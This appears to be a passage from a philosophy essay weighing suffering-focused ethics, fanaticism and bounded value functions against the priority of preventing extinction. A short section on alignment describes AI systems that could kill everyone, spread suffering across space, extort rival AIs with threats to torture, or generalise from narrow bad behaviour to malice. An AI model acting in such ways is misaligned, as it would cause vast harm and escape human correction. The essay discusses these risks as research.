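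Vinding makes his most forceful argument in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, where he asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of trillions of beings. He calls this the Astronomical Atrocity Problem. A very large civilisation would probably contain suffering on that scale even if nearly everyone in it were happy. If one life in a million were dreadful, a population of a billion billion would include a trillion dreadful lives. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally have to say that enough happiness elsewhere makes this acceptable. They also have to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast number of lives barely worth living compensates for any number of hellish ones.

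A third kind of view gives no positive value to creating happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The argument is that nobody misses out by never being born, whereas a person born into misery has grounds for complaint. Philosophers call the claim that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one doesn't make it better, the asymmetry. Someone can accept this without thinking that suffering outweighs happiness within a single life.

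### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that one threshold view follows from principles that many people find plausible, even though such views can look like an overreaction to horrifying examples. He aims to find out what we would have to give up to avoid this conclusion, which he doesn't endorse.

The argument has two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are not quite worth living. The second is that however many wonderful lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if each is only slightly bad.

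Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive (if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

The first step is to show that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise.

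By the second premise, adding any number of wonderful lives makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with them. Replacing all those slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. So adding wonderful lives along with a single tortured life makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives there are.

Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations doesn't help much. The threshold might then rise from one tortured life to ten billion, but Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. To keep the expected number of tortured lives under ten billion, each person's chance of living one would have to be below one in a billion billion.

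Someone who rejects the first premise will probably have to accept that enough lives just below the line are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Rejecting the second means accepting that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory of this kind that gives each life two scores, one for deep matters such as meaning and autonomy and one for more trivial goods and bads. Its simplest version compares totals of the second score only when totals of the first are equal.

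The second premise also affects how we judge the present world. American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and wild animals that die soon after birth are far more numerous. If most of these lives are slightly bad and the second premise is true, the world today could easily be bad on balance. An optimist who rejects the premise can say that the best human lives outweigh all these slightly bad ones.

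I expect many readers to give up one of the premises rather than accept the threshold, but they are then left with a claim most people would reject if they heard it first.

### Would an empty world be best?

The standard objection to these views is that they seem to favour extinction. If only suffering counts, the surest way to minimise it is to end all sentient life at once, and many philosophers consider this objection decisive. A threshold view has nearly the same result if even one future life is likely to fall below the threshold. So does the asymmetry, because some future lives will be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that it is hard to interpret neutrality about creating people without giving some reason to favour an empty future. Other philosophers dispute this.

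Mogensen considers two replies on behalf of the threshold view. The first is that the threshold could be so extreme that we can't be confident anyone will ever have a life that bad, which is hard to believe of a civilisation with 10²⁸ people. The second, better reply is that a ranking of populations doesn't determine what anyone should do. People may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the total value of future lives, and killing people violates their rights even if the resulting world contains less suffering.

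Thresholds also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. If no benefit can outweigh one tortured life, and people multiply values by probabilities in the usual way, then no benefit can outweigh a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a life. Almost any policy that affects many people carries some chance of that. An exchange rate avoids this problem, and it implies that an empty world is better only if the future's bads, once weighted, exceed its goods.

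The thought that no happiness could justify torture may also come from an objection to wronging someone, or to being complicit in the wrong. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a joyful city depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child and they don't want to be complicit. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to make the world better. When he imagines that the child lives far away and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, he no longer feels that her misery outweighs the city's happiness.

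### How people trade happiness against suffering

Psychologists have asked people how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants in this group said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group gave nearly the same answer about the share of happy time within each person's life.

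Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love. In another study, the researchers therefore told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the people in the imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average requirement fell to 62%, or about 1.6 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, which is what someone who weighs the two equally would say.

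A third study gave 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. Mild unhappiness was −1 and mild happiness +1. The last column of the table shows how much weight a unit of suffering would have to get for the average answer to be a break-even point.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Implied weight on suffering |
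|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 1.8 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 0.05 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 162 |

No single exchange rate between happiness and suffering fits these answers. On average, participants wanted a clear majority to be blissful to make up for a minority who were barely unhappy, yet they accepted a world where 18% suffered the worst torment imaginable and the rest were barely happy. Their answers varied with intensity, but far too little for the numbers on the scale to mean what the researchers intended.

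The result was different when Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to rate adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding a blissful person scored 5.06, and adding a miserable one scored 3.08. Both scores are about one point from the neutral score of 4, so participants supported neither neutrality nor the asymmetry. But in the team's pilot study, where a button on a magical machine would create the person, creating a happy person scored 4.4 and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4. That looks like strong support for the asymmetry, although only the framing had changed.

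*Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, by Reinstein, reports two expert reviews of the research. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suspects that the apparent extra weight on suffering came from the wording of the question. The researchers asked when a world would be "overall positive", and people might also require a clear majority of unhappy people before calling it overall negative. The other reviewer objects that an average of conflicting moral positions may not be anyone's actual view.

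Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from these surveys that the public's average views support a focus on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry found in the surveys to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for humanity. The surveys only weakly support either conclusion. They suggest that many people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but how much more depends heavily on the question asked.

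### The two plans with extra weight on suffering

Plans A and B can show what an exchange rate would change. Suppose the surviving future worth 10 contains 12 units of good and 2 of bad, and each unit of bad counts w times as much as a unit of good. That future is then worth 12 − 2w. Extinction is still worth 0, and the chance of survival is still 80%.

Plan A prevents extinction. Plan B adds 2.5 units of good to surviving futures. Plan C removes the 2 units of bad and adds half a unit of good. The table shows how much each plan adds to the expected value of the future.

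| Weight on bads (w) | Plan A: prevent extinction | Plan B: add goods | Plan C: remove bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | −1.6 | 2.0 | 16.4 |

Extra weight on suffering makes Plan A (preventing extinction) worse, because the future it saves contains suffering, whereas risk aversion usually made it better. When the weight on suffering is w = 4, Plan B (adding goods) is two and a half times as valuable as Plan A, and Plan C (removing bads) is more than eight times as valuable. At w = 6, survival is worth no more than extinction. If creating happy lives has no value and bads have their ordinary weight, Plan A loses 0.4, Plan B gains nothing and Plan C gains 1.6. This calculation leaves out the harm extinction would do to people already alive.

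So this asymmetry is a reason to prevent bad kinds of survival. It also weakens the case for preventing extinction, by an amount that depends on the ratio of goods to bads. Survival is better than extinction as long as w is less than that ratio, which is 6 in the example. If the future had 100 units of good for each unit of bad and were still worth 10 at equal weights, Plan A would gain 1.8 even at w = 10.

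In a footnote, MacAskill says his draft work estimates w at around 4 to 10, meaning that bads deserve more weight than goods under moral uncertainty, but not vastly more. Moral uncertainty here means spreading one's confidence over several ethical theories and giving each some influence. In the example, survival goes from modestly good to worse than extinction as w rises within this range.

He nevertheless suspects, though he is far from certain, that work on the upside should generally take priority over work on s-risks. He expects people to miss opportunities to create goods more often than they create bads, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. The example shows why the first reason matters. If the best feasible future has 100 units of good and no bad, surviving futures lack 88 of those units and contain only 2 units of bad. At w = 10, supplying all the missing goods would add about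 70 points of expected value, and removing all the bads would add 16. The two gains would be equal only at w = 44.

This compares whole problems, and Plan C is still better than Plan B at any weight above 1. MacAskill's preference therefore depends on how much harder it is to remove a unit of bad than to add a unit of good. At w = 10, removing a unit of bad would have to be about ten times as hard as adding a unit of good for the two to be equally worthwhile.

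### Gloor on extinction and space settlement

The 2 units of bad in the example could come from ordinary hardship spread across every surviving future, or from a 2% chance of a future with 100 units of suffering. Gloor thinks people who give suffering strong priority should worry mainly about the second.

He imagines that 10% of futures continue on Earth much as now, with today's poverty, disease and factory farming. In another 10%, civilisation spreads through space and creates suffering on an astronomical scale. Turning all the Earthbound futures into paradises would prevent far less suffering than making the space scenario one percentage point less likely. Even a civilisation in which 99% of people flourish and 1% suffer greatly would count as an s-risk if it were large enough.

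Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. He puts the cut-off very roughly at views on which preventing extreme suffering is 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the greatest happiness. MacAskill's figure of 4 to 10 times is well below that, so his priorities would probably be upside-focused on Gloor's classification.

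For people above the cut-off, preventing extinction looks doubtful because a surviving humanity could settle space and spread suffering there. Settlers could also relieve any suffering that already exists elsewhere, but the visible universe seems empty, so Gloor thinks there is more to lose than to gain from settling space.

Gloor estimates an 80–90% chance that a large nuclear or biological catastrophe would only delay space settlement, because survivors would eventually rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make settlement only 10–20% more likely. It would also avoid a recovery that might leave the world with worse values and more conflict. He tentatively concludes that, from a downside-focused perspective, the harm from making settlement more likely outweighs this benefit.

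Gloor also doubts the argument that humanity should survive first and decide later whether to settle space. He thinks this helps mainly if careful and compassionate people control the future, and they would avoid most disasters anyway. Most of the expected suffering comes from futures in which such people never get control, and keeping humanity alive does little about those.

He still thinks people with downside-focused values shouldn't increase extinction risk, because nearly everyone else has strong reasons to oppose it and cooperating with them can achieve more. He also grants that such a view can be combined with duties to people who want humanity to continue.

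### Alignment and near misses

Unlike a nuclear war or a pandemic, an AI system that killed everyone might go on to settle space, because more energy and materials are useful for almost any large goal. A system indifferent to suffering could then cause a great deal of it as a by-product. Besides the exploitation of digital minds, Gloor mentions simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient animals, and conflicts in which one AI system threatens to create suffering in order to extort another. Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer, but he thinks even a 5% chance would matter a great deal at this scale.

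Alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, could prevent much of this suffering. A superintelligent system with compassionate goals would run fewer simulations and accept less efficient designs to avoid creating minds that suffer. So alignment work can appeal to people who doubt the value of preventing extinction by other means.

Alignment work also changes how AI systems fail. A system with goals unrelated to human values has no particular reason to create minds, but one with nearly human values may create enormous numbers of them, and a small mistake could make their lives terrible. Gloor gives the example of a system that is meant to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstands what makes minds happy. Other near misses include a system that permanently adopts a definition of suffering that leaves out simpler digital minds, and one that faithfully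 serves people with hateful values. Even a successfully aligned system might attract threats from rivals, since a threat to torture people works only against somebody who cares about them.

An illustration shows how common near misses would have to be for alignment work to do harm. Suppose that outright failure produces 5 units of bad and no good, success produces 100 of good and 1 of bad, and a near miss produces 100 of bad and no good. Alignment work prevents some outright failures, and most of those become successes. The work does more harm than good if near misses make up more than this share of the failures it prevents:

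| Moral view | Highest tolerable share of near misses |
|---|---|
| Goods and bads count equally | 52% |
| Bads count ten times as much | 13% |
| Only bads count | 4% |

The inputs are invented, and the worst near misses may be much rarer than 4%. Gloor expects most flawed attempts to cause no more suffering than outright failure would. But the table shows why two people who agree on the probabilities could disagree about whether a particular alignment project is worth the risk.

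Overall, Gloor judges that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to near misses, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them. He favours systems that people can correct after deployment and advises against trying to build a complete account of human values into early designs. He also supports policies that prevent a rushed race to build AI. Much of this would appeal equally to people who care mainly about the upside.

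### Whether anyone can reduce s-risks

People who work on s-risks have raised doubts about this programme. Gloor thinks extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones, because future people would aim for the good ones, while the worst outcomes require things to go wrong in very specific ways. A low probability doesn't remove the case for preventing an outcome that is bad enough, but does make it harder to tell which actions help.

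In January 2025, Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk after six years of treating s-risks as the most important problem. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Clifton explains that he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether work meant to reduce s-risks increases or decreases expected suffering. The organisation's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, accepted that the low probability of the worst outcomes makes it hard to find reliable ways to prevent them, but they still thought the work should continue.

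The Center on Long-Term Risk has since put more effort into problems it can study in current AI systems. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on how language models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can become malicious more generally, and on whether training in zero-sum games makes models spiteful. It also covers safe Pareto improvements, ways of bargaining that leave every party at least as well off and could make conflicts between AI systems less destructive. A separate project looks for conditions under which these interventions might backfire, and the organisation acknowledges that trying to promote safe Pareto improvements might even undermine them.

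In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding says he remains sceptical that we are clueless about the long term. He argues that even if we are, people can still try to reduce suffering by relying on moral views that don't require long-term predictions, or by cultivating virtues.

MacAskill cites the change of leadership as evidence that s-risks are hard to reduce, and uses it to support work on the upside. Clifton's doubts support that work less clearly, because he also thinks it plausible that we are clueless about attempts to improve total welfare in general, including attempts to bring about a near-best future. He responded by moving part of his time to funding animal welfare, but he isn't sure that this avoids the same problem.

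## Does the worry about fanaticism count against the upside, the downside or both?

Even if everyone agreed about which actions help, many people would resist giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such a choice in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. One option is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives in our solar system, with no war and hardly any suffering. The other is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

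On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. About 10²² stars are accessible. If each supported as much good as common-sense utopia gets from one star, a 0.001% chance of a future that reached them all would be worth 10¹⁷ times as much as a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Hardly anyone would take that gamble. Someone who holds the linear view could also refuse it, since Forethought points out that the view is only about how valuable the gamble is, not whether anyone should take it.

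*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance of V at that probability is better than v for certain. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) extends the definition to disasters: for every bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of something so extreme that the chance is worse than the bad outcome for certain. The worry about fanaticism could therefore count against pursuing extremely good futures, against trying to prevent the worst ones, or against both.

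### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. She can buy bed nets that are sure to save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. There is a tiny chance that the research would succeed only with her donation and would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson feels as strongly as anyone that she should buy the bed nets, but he doesn't trust that intuition. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their intuitions about much smaller chances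 are poor evidence.

Another argument leads to fanaticism by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working. If each ticket is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first.

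The obvious place to stop is where extra years add almost nothing to a life that is already so long. But if additional good also counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it, then the importance of saving lives today depends, oddly, on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A donor might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity, even though she can't affect the ancient Egyptians. Wilkinson returns to this objection in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* and defends its premises against criticism from Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell.

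One argument against fanaticism, which Wilkinson attributes to the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that nobody lives long enough for bets at odds of a billion to one to pay off, even though maximising expected value does well over a very long series of independent bets. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and countless people are making such bets. If they all accept good long shots, some will succeed. This reply is less convincing for AI catastrophe, where the bets aren't independent. But the combined effect of everyone working to prevent it may not be tiny.

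### Every way out has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that the deathbed story leaves three options. One can be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, and accept every trade the devil offers. One can be timid, and at some point refuse to accept a tiny fall in the probability of the prize, however much larger the prize becomes. Or one can deny that betterness is transitive.

Recklessness creates trouble when the possible prizes have no limit. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than every prize it could yield. A reckless person who played it would want to trade whatever she won for another go. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits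 of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything looking for it instead of building a utopia.

Timidity causes trouble even when no probability is small. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life are worth almost as much as any number of happy years could be. One coin toss gives someone ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person prefers the first toss, because they give the extra second of misery more weight than all the extra happy years.

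Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think that taking the idea of giving it up more seriously is a fair response to their paradox. They also show that recklessness is hard to avoid for someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct. If she weighs the theories by expected utility and gives any credence to a reckless one, her overall preferences will be reckless too, because adding an unbounded function to bounded ones gives an unbounded total.

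The paradox makes it unreasonable to reject a theory merely for being fanatical or timid. A person can still decide that some degree of timidity is the least bad option.

### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to be timid is to use a bounded value function, which has a limit that no outcome can exceed. If x is the amount of good in a future, one such function is

v(x) = x / (x + 1)

It rises quickly at first, then flattens out just below 1. Suppose common-sense utopia contains 9 units of good and a near-best future contains 9 billion.

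| | Amount of good (x) | Linear value | Value with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Near-best future | 9 billion | 9 billion | 0.9999999999 |

With the ceiling, going from extinction to common-sense utopia adds 0.9 and going from there to a near-best future adds only 0.1, so preventing extinction is nine times as important as the upgrade. On the linear view, the upgrade is about a billion times as important as preventing extinction. Someone with a linear view would give up common-sense utopia for any chance of a near-best future above one in a billion, while someone with this ceiling would want a chance of at least 90%.

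This is the strongest argument from a dislike of fanaticism for prioritizing the prevention of catastrophe. It is much stronger than the argument from risk aversion, which about doubled the importance of preventing extinction. But it works only if people who avoid extinction will get something close to common-sense utopia anyway. If survival leads to a future with only 1 unit of good, v is 0.5, and the upgrade to a near-best future is as valuable as survival. With 0.1 units, v is about 0.09, and the upgrade is ten times as valuable as survival.

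Uncertainty about what survivors will achieve also weakens the argument. Suppose there is a 20% risk of extinction, and survivors have an even chance of common-sense utopia, worth 0.9, or a wasted future worth nothing. Removing the risk of extinction adds 0.09 to the expected value, while making common-sense utopia certain for survivors adds 0.36, four times as much. The ceiling makes it unimportant to do better than common-sense utopia, but still leaves plenty of reason to prevent mediocre futures.

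Someone who adopts a ceiling to avoid fanaticism about the upside also can no longer appeal to astronomical numbers when arguing for preventing extinction. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) quotes an estimate by Bostrom that civilisation could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even if that figure has a 1% chance of being right, lowering extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would save an expected 10³⁰ lives. With the ceiling, the same reduction is worth at most 10⁻²⁰. If common-sense utopia lasted a million years and people lived to 100, it would contain about 10¹⁵ lives, and one more life would still be worth around 9,000 times as much as that reduction in risk.

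### Where the ceiling could go

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a plausible ceiling would make the future easy to perfect. They begin their reply by asking what the ceiling applies to.

The most natural answer is that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, so it probably contains many other civilisations. If so, anything humanity does makes only a tiny difference to the total. A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so this ceiling gives the same priorities as a linear view. For example, if the rest of the universe contains 10¹⁵ units of good, then with the function above, adding a near-best future is still about a billion times as valuable as adding common-sense utopia.

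The mathematics is right, but this part of the reply works only for someone who is almost certain that the universe is full. If humanity is alone, the choice between extinction and survival changes v by 0.9. If there are 10¹⁵ units elsewhere, nothing humanity does changes v by more than about 10⁻²⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of being alone therefore outweighs the case where the universe is full, and preventing extinction is again nine times as important as the upgrade.

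Beckstead and Thomas find the same pattern in an imaginary utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. A person with a bounded value function might choose to help a few people slightly if this conspiracy theory is true over helping everyone alive if it is false, because value is far from its ceiling only in the unlikely case that the theory is true. A high enough ceiling would avoid this, since value would be nearly linear whether or not anyone else exists. But it would also make common-sense utopia a tiny fraction of what is possible, which is the conclusion people mostly adopt a ceiling to avoid. Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about high ceilings. A low ceiling can still favour preventing catastrophe, but only because of what happens in a universe that may well not be ours.

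A person could instead apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. The figures in the table then stay the same whatever other civilisations do. But Forethought objects that this violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level. Someone with this view might choose an option that gives the universe a lower chance of reaching every level of value, because it makes humanity's contribution look better. That is a serious problem for anyone who cares about how much good there is, but less of one for somebody who thinks humanity is responsible only for its own part.

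### Goods and bads under a ceiling

The last part of the reply concerns futures that contain both good and bad. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads (b) from the goods (g) and then applies the function, giving v(g − b). Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and the bads first and then subtracts the second result from the first, giving v(g) − v(b) if goods and bads have the same limit. The two methods can give very different results.

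| Future | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units of good, no bad | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 billion good, 9 bad | Almost 1 | 0.1 |
| 9 billion good, 90 million bad | Almost 1 | About 0 |
| 9 billion and 9 good, 9 billion bad | 0.9 | About 0 |

With separate aggregation, the vast future in the second row is ruined if one part in a billion of it is bad, because its goods are already at their limit and can't compensate for any more bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill's own figure is even more extreme, at one part in 10²². If common-sense utopia around a single star is at least halfway to the limit on goods, then a single star's worth of bads is at least halfway to the limit on bads, and would be enough to remove most of the value of a civilisation spread over 10²² stars. So a near-best future would have to be almost completely free of bads.

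This part of the reply succeeds against anyone who uses separate aggregation and expects a large future, because preventing extinction would then save something of little value. But the argument gives almost no support to work on making the future more magnificent. Removing the 9 units of bad from the future in the second row would add as much value as common-sense utopia. Under MacAskill's division, this counts as improving the value given survival, though most people would call it preventing a downside.

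With joint aggregation, a small share of bads does little harm, so survival can be enough for a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to the fourth row. They imagine millions of galaxies of goods that exactly balance a million galaxies of bads, making the whole no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star then makes it a great future. They find it strange that such a small change could matter so much. It is strange, but Beckstead and Thomas lead us to expect this kind of strangeness from any way of avoiding fanaticism. The case for prioritizing the prevention of extinction then depends on a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution, with goods and bads counted jointly. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this set of views is narrow and implausible, though they don't show that it is incoherent.

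### Floors and missing floors

A value function can also have a lower limit, so that after a certain point, further suffering hardly counts. Suppose that below zero the function mirrors its upper half, so a future with 9 units more bad than good has a value of −0.9. People in that future could keep what they have, or take a gamble with an 11% chance of getting back to zero and an 89% chance of making things a billion times worse. The gamble scores about −0.89, so by this function they should take it.

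Forethought rejects any lower limit low enough to matter in a comparison but high enough for real futures to approach it, partly because of gambles like this. With separate aggregation, such a limit could also make it right to add an enormous amount of suffering for a small amount of happiness in a world with many bads and no goods. Beckstead and Thomas are more sceptical of a lower limit than of an upper one, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. These objections are convincing. A desperate person might make a reckless bet with her own life, but the same bet looks indefensible when billions of other lives are at stake.

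Removing the floor but keeping the ceiling creates the opposite problem, fanaticism about suffering. Suppose v(x) is still x/(x + 1) for good futures but is x for bad ones. A near-best future is then worth about 1, and an equally bad future is worth −9 billion. A gamble with a one-in-eight-billion chance of the bad future and a near-best future otherwise has an expected value of about −0.1, so extinction would be better. This result doesn't depend on Pettigrew's risk function, and it is more extreme than a fixed exchange rate, because the ratio between the values of the worst and best futures keeps growing as civilisation gets larger.

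Forethought notes that views with a ceiling and no floor may favour extinction for this reason, unless an alien civilisation would probably settle the same region and do worse. So the most natural way to avoid fanaticism about happiness makes the risk of extinction less important and the risk of vast suffering overwhelmingly important. Anyone who wants a view with a ceiling to support preventing extinction has to add a floor and accept the gambles it permits.

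People may reasonably be unsure which of these views is right. Forethought gives an example with two options:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 with no limits and 0.8 with a ceiling. The worst feasible future is worth −1 with no limits or with limits at both ends, and −10,000 with a ceiling alone. The options then score as follows:

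| | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

If each view gets a third of the weight, the averages are about 0.5 for the safety-focused option and −333 for the upside-focused one. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view. If we instead assume that suffering is equally bad on the view without limits and the view with only a ceiling, the scores in the first column become 10,000 times as large, and the upside-focused option's average is about ten times the other's. Forethought also tries a statistical method that gives each view an equal spread of values, which puts the safety-focused option slightly ahead.

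Forethought prefers the second and third methods to the first, because the first would make the unlimited view far less influential if astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was bigger than they had thought. This is a good objection, but it doesn't settle how to compare the views, and Forethought draws no strong conclusion. For now, someone who divides their confidence among these views can't say that moral uncertainty supports either option.

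### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities without changing how outcomes are valued. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a 1714 letter. The simplest version treats any outcome whose probability is below a set threshold as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Ten happy years" may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a probability far below the threshold, and ignoring all of them would make the ten years worthless.

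They suggest a better version called tail discounting. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, ignores a small slice of probability at each end except to break ties, and takes the expected value of the rest. This solves the problem of description but leaves a sharp threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a chance of creating one life if the first chance were a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold and the second a trillionth of a per cent above it.

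If people ignore the best and worst 0.01% of possibilities in Pettigrew's model of four futures, the long happy and long miserable futures both disappear. The only reason left to prevent extinction is the mediocre future humanity would have if it survived. A donation to the Happy Future Fund then adds about a million units of value instead of a billion, still far more than saving a hundred children would add. This tail discounting would also remove Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction.

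The results are different for someone more optimistic about the future. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, a near-best future has a 10% chance if humanity survives, far above any reasonable threshold for discounting. If that person also gives vast suffering a one-in-a-million chance, tail discounting leaves the upside intact and removes the worst of the downside. Whether tail discounting counts against the upside or the downside therefore depends on which is less likely, and people disagree widely about that.

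### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney tries to separate reasonable long shots from absurd ones without choosing a threshold. He thinks the common intuition is that people may decline extreme long shots, not that accepting them is irrational. He relies on stochastic dominance, which is usually too weak to settle such choices. A sure gain gives a better chance of getting at least a little, and a gamble gives a better chance of getting a lot, so neither dominates.

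This changes if the chooser cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is. Suppose the safe option adds one unit for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-a-million chance of adding an enormous amount. The safe option helps the world reach a given total only if everything else falls short of it by one unit or less. The risky option can help when the shortfall is much larger, though only one time in a million. If the uncertainty is wide enough, shortfalls of one unit or less are so rare that the risky option gives a better chance of reaching any given total. It then dominates the safe option, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

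Wilkinson gives the condition for Cauchy distributions, which have heavy tails. The spread of the uncertainty must be at least the sure gain divided by the probability of winning. For a sure gain of one life and a one-in-a-million chance, that is a spread of a million lives, which is tiny compared with our uncertainty about other planets. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney expects the argument to cover many gambles with a probability of at least one in a billion, and probably some with lower probabilities. For any given degree of uncertainty, though, the argument stops working once the probability is low enough. It would probably cover a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, but it might not cover a one-in-10²⁰ chance.

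The argument applies equally to a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a magnificent future, so it gives no advantage to work on preventing catastrophe. It does challenge people who worry about fanaticism in both cases. They might have hoped to refuse every long shot, but a principle that almost everyone accepts implies that many long shots are better than the alternatives.

Wilkinson uses the same result against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose one of them prefers the safe option whenever she knows how much value there is elsewhere. Because she is unsure what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, dominance may require her to choose the risky option. Yet she knows that if she spent years studying the subject, she would prefer the safe option whatever she discovered. Wilkinson thinks this conflict is more absurd than fanaticism itself.

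### Is the probability of AI catastrophe tiny?

The risk of an AI catastrophe may be large even though one donor can barely change it. If a donation lowers the risk from 20% to 19.9999999%, the donor has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

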